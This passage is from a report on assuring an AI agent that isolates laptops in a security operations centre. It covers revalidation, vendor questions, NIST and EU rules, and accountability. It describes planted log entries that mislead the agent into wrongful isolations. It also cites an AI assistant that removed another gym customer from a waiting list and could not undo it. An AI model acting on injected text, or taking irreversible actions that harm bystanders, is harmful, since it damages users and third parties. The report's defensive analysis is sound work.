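The evidence applies to one version of the agent in one environment. In the alert triage experiments, AIDA caught most attacks with one small model and missed nearly all of them with another. The company does not need to repeat every test after every change.

| Change | What could go wrong | Evidence to renew |
|---|---|---|
| New model | It may judge the same alert differently | Shadow mode, adversarial tests |
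| New prompt | One added sentence may make the agent act sooner | Shadow mode, adversarial tests |
| New tool | A misled agent can do something new | Forbidden requests, adversarial tests, rollback of the new action |
| New permission | The old claim no longer describes what the agent may do | A new claim and its own evidence |
| New asset register or security software | Barriers may read the wrong data or stop working | Forbidden requests, rollback drill, logs |

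If a vendor replaces the model every two months, the company won't have time to run a new 20-week trial for each version. It could instead replay stored alerts through the new model in a day, then run a shorter live trial. Some of those alerts should come from a reserve that engineers haven't used to adjust the prompt. Until the new evidence is sufficient, the company should keep the old model or require approval again.

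### What to ask the vendor

*Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* lists 38 questions for vendors in two appendices. The Australian Cyber Security Centre explains why each question matters but doesn't set a passing score. The table paraphrases some of them and adds answers that would be useful for the laptop case.

| Question | A useful answer |
|---|---|
| Which security outcomes does the AI measurably improve? | Counts of correct and wrong isolations in working SOCs, by type of alert |
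| What technical controls limit where it can operate? | A full list of its commands, and rules that the customer can test |
| How does it signal low confidence or missing information? | It returns "uncertain" and passes the alert to an analyst |
| What happens when the AI or a data source fails? | It takes no action and notifies the SOC |
| Can the vendor show how the customer would reconstruct an incident? | A demonstration with a real, recorded isolation |
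| Which third-party models and services does it depend on? | Exact versions, with notice before a change |
| Who is accountable for an error, and how does the vendor investigate it? | A named contact, deadlines and a contract clause |

The Centre also suggests asking how the product discourages analysts from trusting it blindly, whether the vendor uses customers' data to retrain models, and in which countries it processes that data.

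An accuracy percentage should come with counts, because "99% accurate" could mean one error in 100 isolations, which is consistent with a true error rate of up to 4.7%, or 100 errors in 10,000, which is consistent with a rate of only up to about 1.2%. Even good counts come from other companies' networks. The Centre says that vendor claims, demonstrations and limited testing aren't enough to show that a tool will perform well in a real environment, so a company can use the answers to choose a product to test, but it still needs to run the test.

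### What NIST has finished

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is developing several documents on AI security, all voluntary for private companies. Some have new titles because an executive order of 29 September 2026 required federal agencies to write "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "artificial intelligence".

NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, formerly the Cyber AI Profile, will apply the institute's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The preliminary draft covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and protecting against AI-enabled attacks. A SOC agent would fall under the first two. NIST accepted comments until 30 January 2026 and held working sessions in April and May. It had planned a fuller public draft for 2026, but the project page lists the status as "Reviewing Comments".

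The overlays are at an earlier stage. An overlay adapts SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, to a particular kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, last updated on 20 October, lists single-agent and multi-agent systems as proposed use cases. The outline available for download covers predictive AI, so a company can't yet use it to check an agent that isolates laptops.

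NIST's work on agent identity is more immediately useful. It began with *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a concept paper on how existing identity standards could apply to agents. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026) followed in October with ten design principles. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, they call for a separate, traceable identity for each agent, minimal and temporary access, and a record that the agent can't alter. They also distinguish an agent's permissions from the actions it decides to attempt.

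NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every principle. It plans to demonstrate solutions and publish a practice guide with example implementations. A company can restrict its agent's credentials before the guide is published, since tightly scoped tokens that work only for a particular service already exist, according to NIST. NIST also warns that moving to a modern authorisation system doesn't automatically remove overly broad access.

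The finished document closest to the laptop case is NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices. It is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but may also apply to companies that deploy them. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that the document recommends drills, ways to stop agent activity quickly, and a risk assessment before work begins. Work should start or resume only when the organisation's leaders are satisfied with it.

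Its definition of a "control incident" is too narrow for an assurance case, though. It covers only significant actions that breach the operator's controls and that neither the operator nor an attacker instructed. If a planted log entry makes the agent isolate a healthy laptop, the isolation doesn't count, because an attacker supplied the instruction. The company should still record it as an error, since the employee loses the use of the laptop whether or not an attacker was involved.

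NIST also plans to update its main incident-response guide. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, one part would cover cybersecurity incidents and a possible second part would cover harm from malfunctions or unintended actions. If an agent isolated a system by mistake, with no attacker involved, the incident would belong in the second part, which NIST hasn't yet committed to producing.

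Mondaq's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* argues that NIST's wider work on agents has turned their risks into a "regulatory compliance obligation". That claim is premature for private companies because the planned guidelines are voluntary, although customers or insurers might require them by contract. No standard yet specifies how many isolations an agent must complete without error before it can act alone, or how to count 25 alerts from the same mistake.

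### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act is binding, but its strictest duties probably don't apply to the laptop agent. Those duties apply to high-risk uses, which include safety components in the operation of critical infrastructure, such as electricity and water supply. Recital 55 says that components intended solely for cybersecurity don't count as safety components, though recitals only guide how a law is interpreted and aren't binding.

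The exclusion depends on the word "solely" and doesn't cover the other high-risk categories. An agent that isolates laptops and also controls pumps at a water company could fall outside the exclusion. A system that monitors employees' behaviour to evaluate their performance could be high-risk under the employment category, even if its owner bought it for security.

The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, postponed the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses on the Act's list, including infrastructure and employment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. An organisation that deploys a high-risk system will then have to assign competent people to oversee it and generally keep its logs for at least six months. The Act also requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but it sets no number, so it doesn't settle whether an error rate of 1% or 2%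 is acceptable.

### Who answers for a wrong action

Suppose the agent disconnects the payment server for an hour. The model maker had released an update that gave more weight to a planted log entry, and the security vendor had installed it without telling its customers. The company had listed the server as a laptop and never tested the barrier. Any one of the three could have prevented the outage, so it isn't useful to ask which one caused it.

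The shoppers who lost their orders will reasonably expect the company to put things right. The Australian Cyber Security Centre also wants accountability to remain with the human defender rather than the AI. The contract and the law that governs it determine whether the company can recover its losses from the vendor, so the contract should assign duties according to what each party controls. The vendor can be responsible for announcing changes, the model maker for supporting a fixed version, and the company for permissions and the asset register. If the company has no direct contract with the model maker, it needs the vendor to pass that duty on.

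Participants at the NIST workshop saw a need for stronger contract terms on incident notification and vendor responsibilities, according to ExecutiveGov. Public disclosures are a poor substitute for such terms. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* describes 59 public incidents collected by Manifold Security. Only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the root cause, 12% gave the exact model and version, and the median delay was 70 days. Manifold works in AI security and its collection isn't a random sample, but if a company learned of a faulty model update after 70 days, its agent would have isolated about 190 laptops in the meantime.

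The contract should therefore require the vendor to report serious incidents, including those caused by planted text, within a fixed number of hours. It should also require the vendor to provide the logs and version details the company needs for its own investigation. If the vendor won't agree, the company can still use the product to recommend isolations, with an analyst making each decision.

Some wrong actions also harm people who have no contract with any of the parties. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) cites a news report about an AI assistant that changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes for its user. The assistant removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo this. The Directorate advises users to approve agents' actions and tells online services to secure their systems, but doesn't say who owed the other customer a place.

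Inside the company, the person who answers for the agent must have the power to control it. Blaming the night analyst for the payment server outage won't make another one less likely if the analyst can't stop the agent or change its limits. The head of incident response should answer for the agent, because they can do both and signed the case that allowed it to act.
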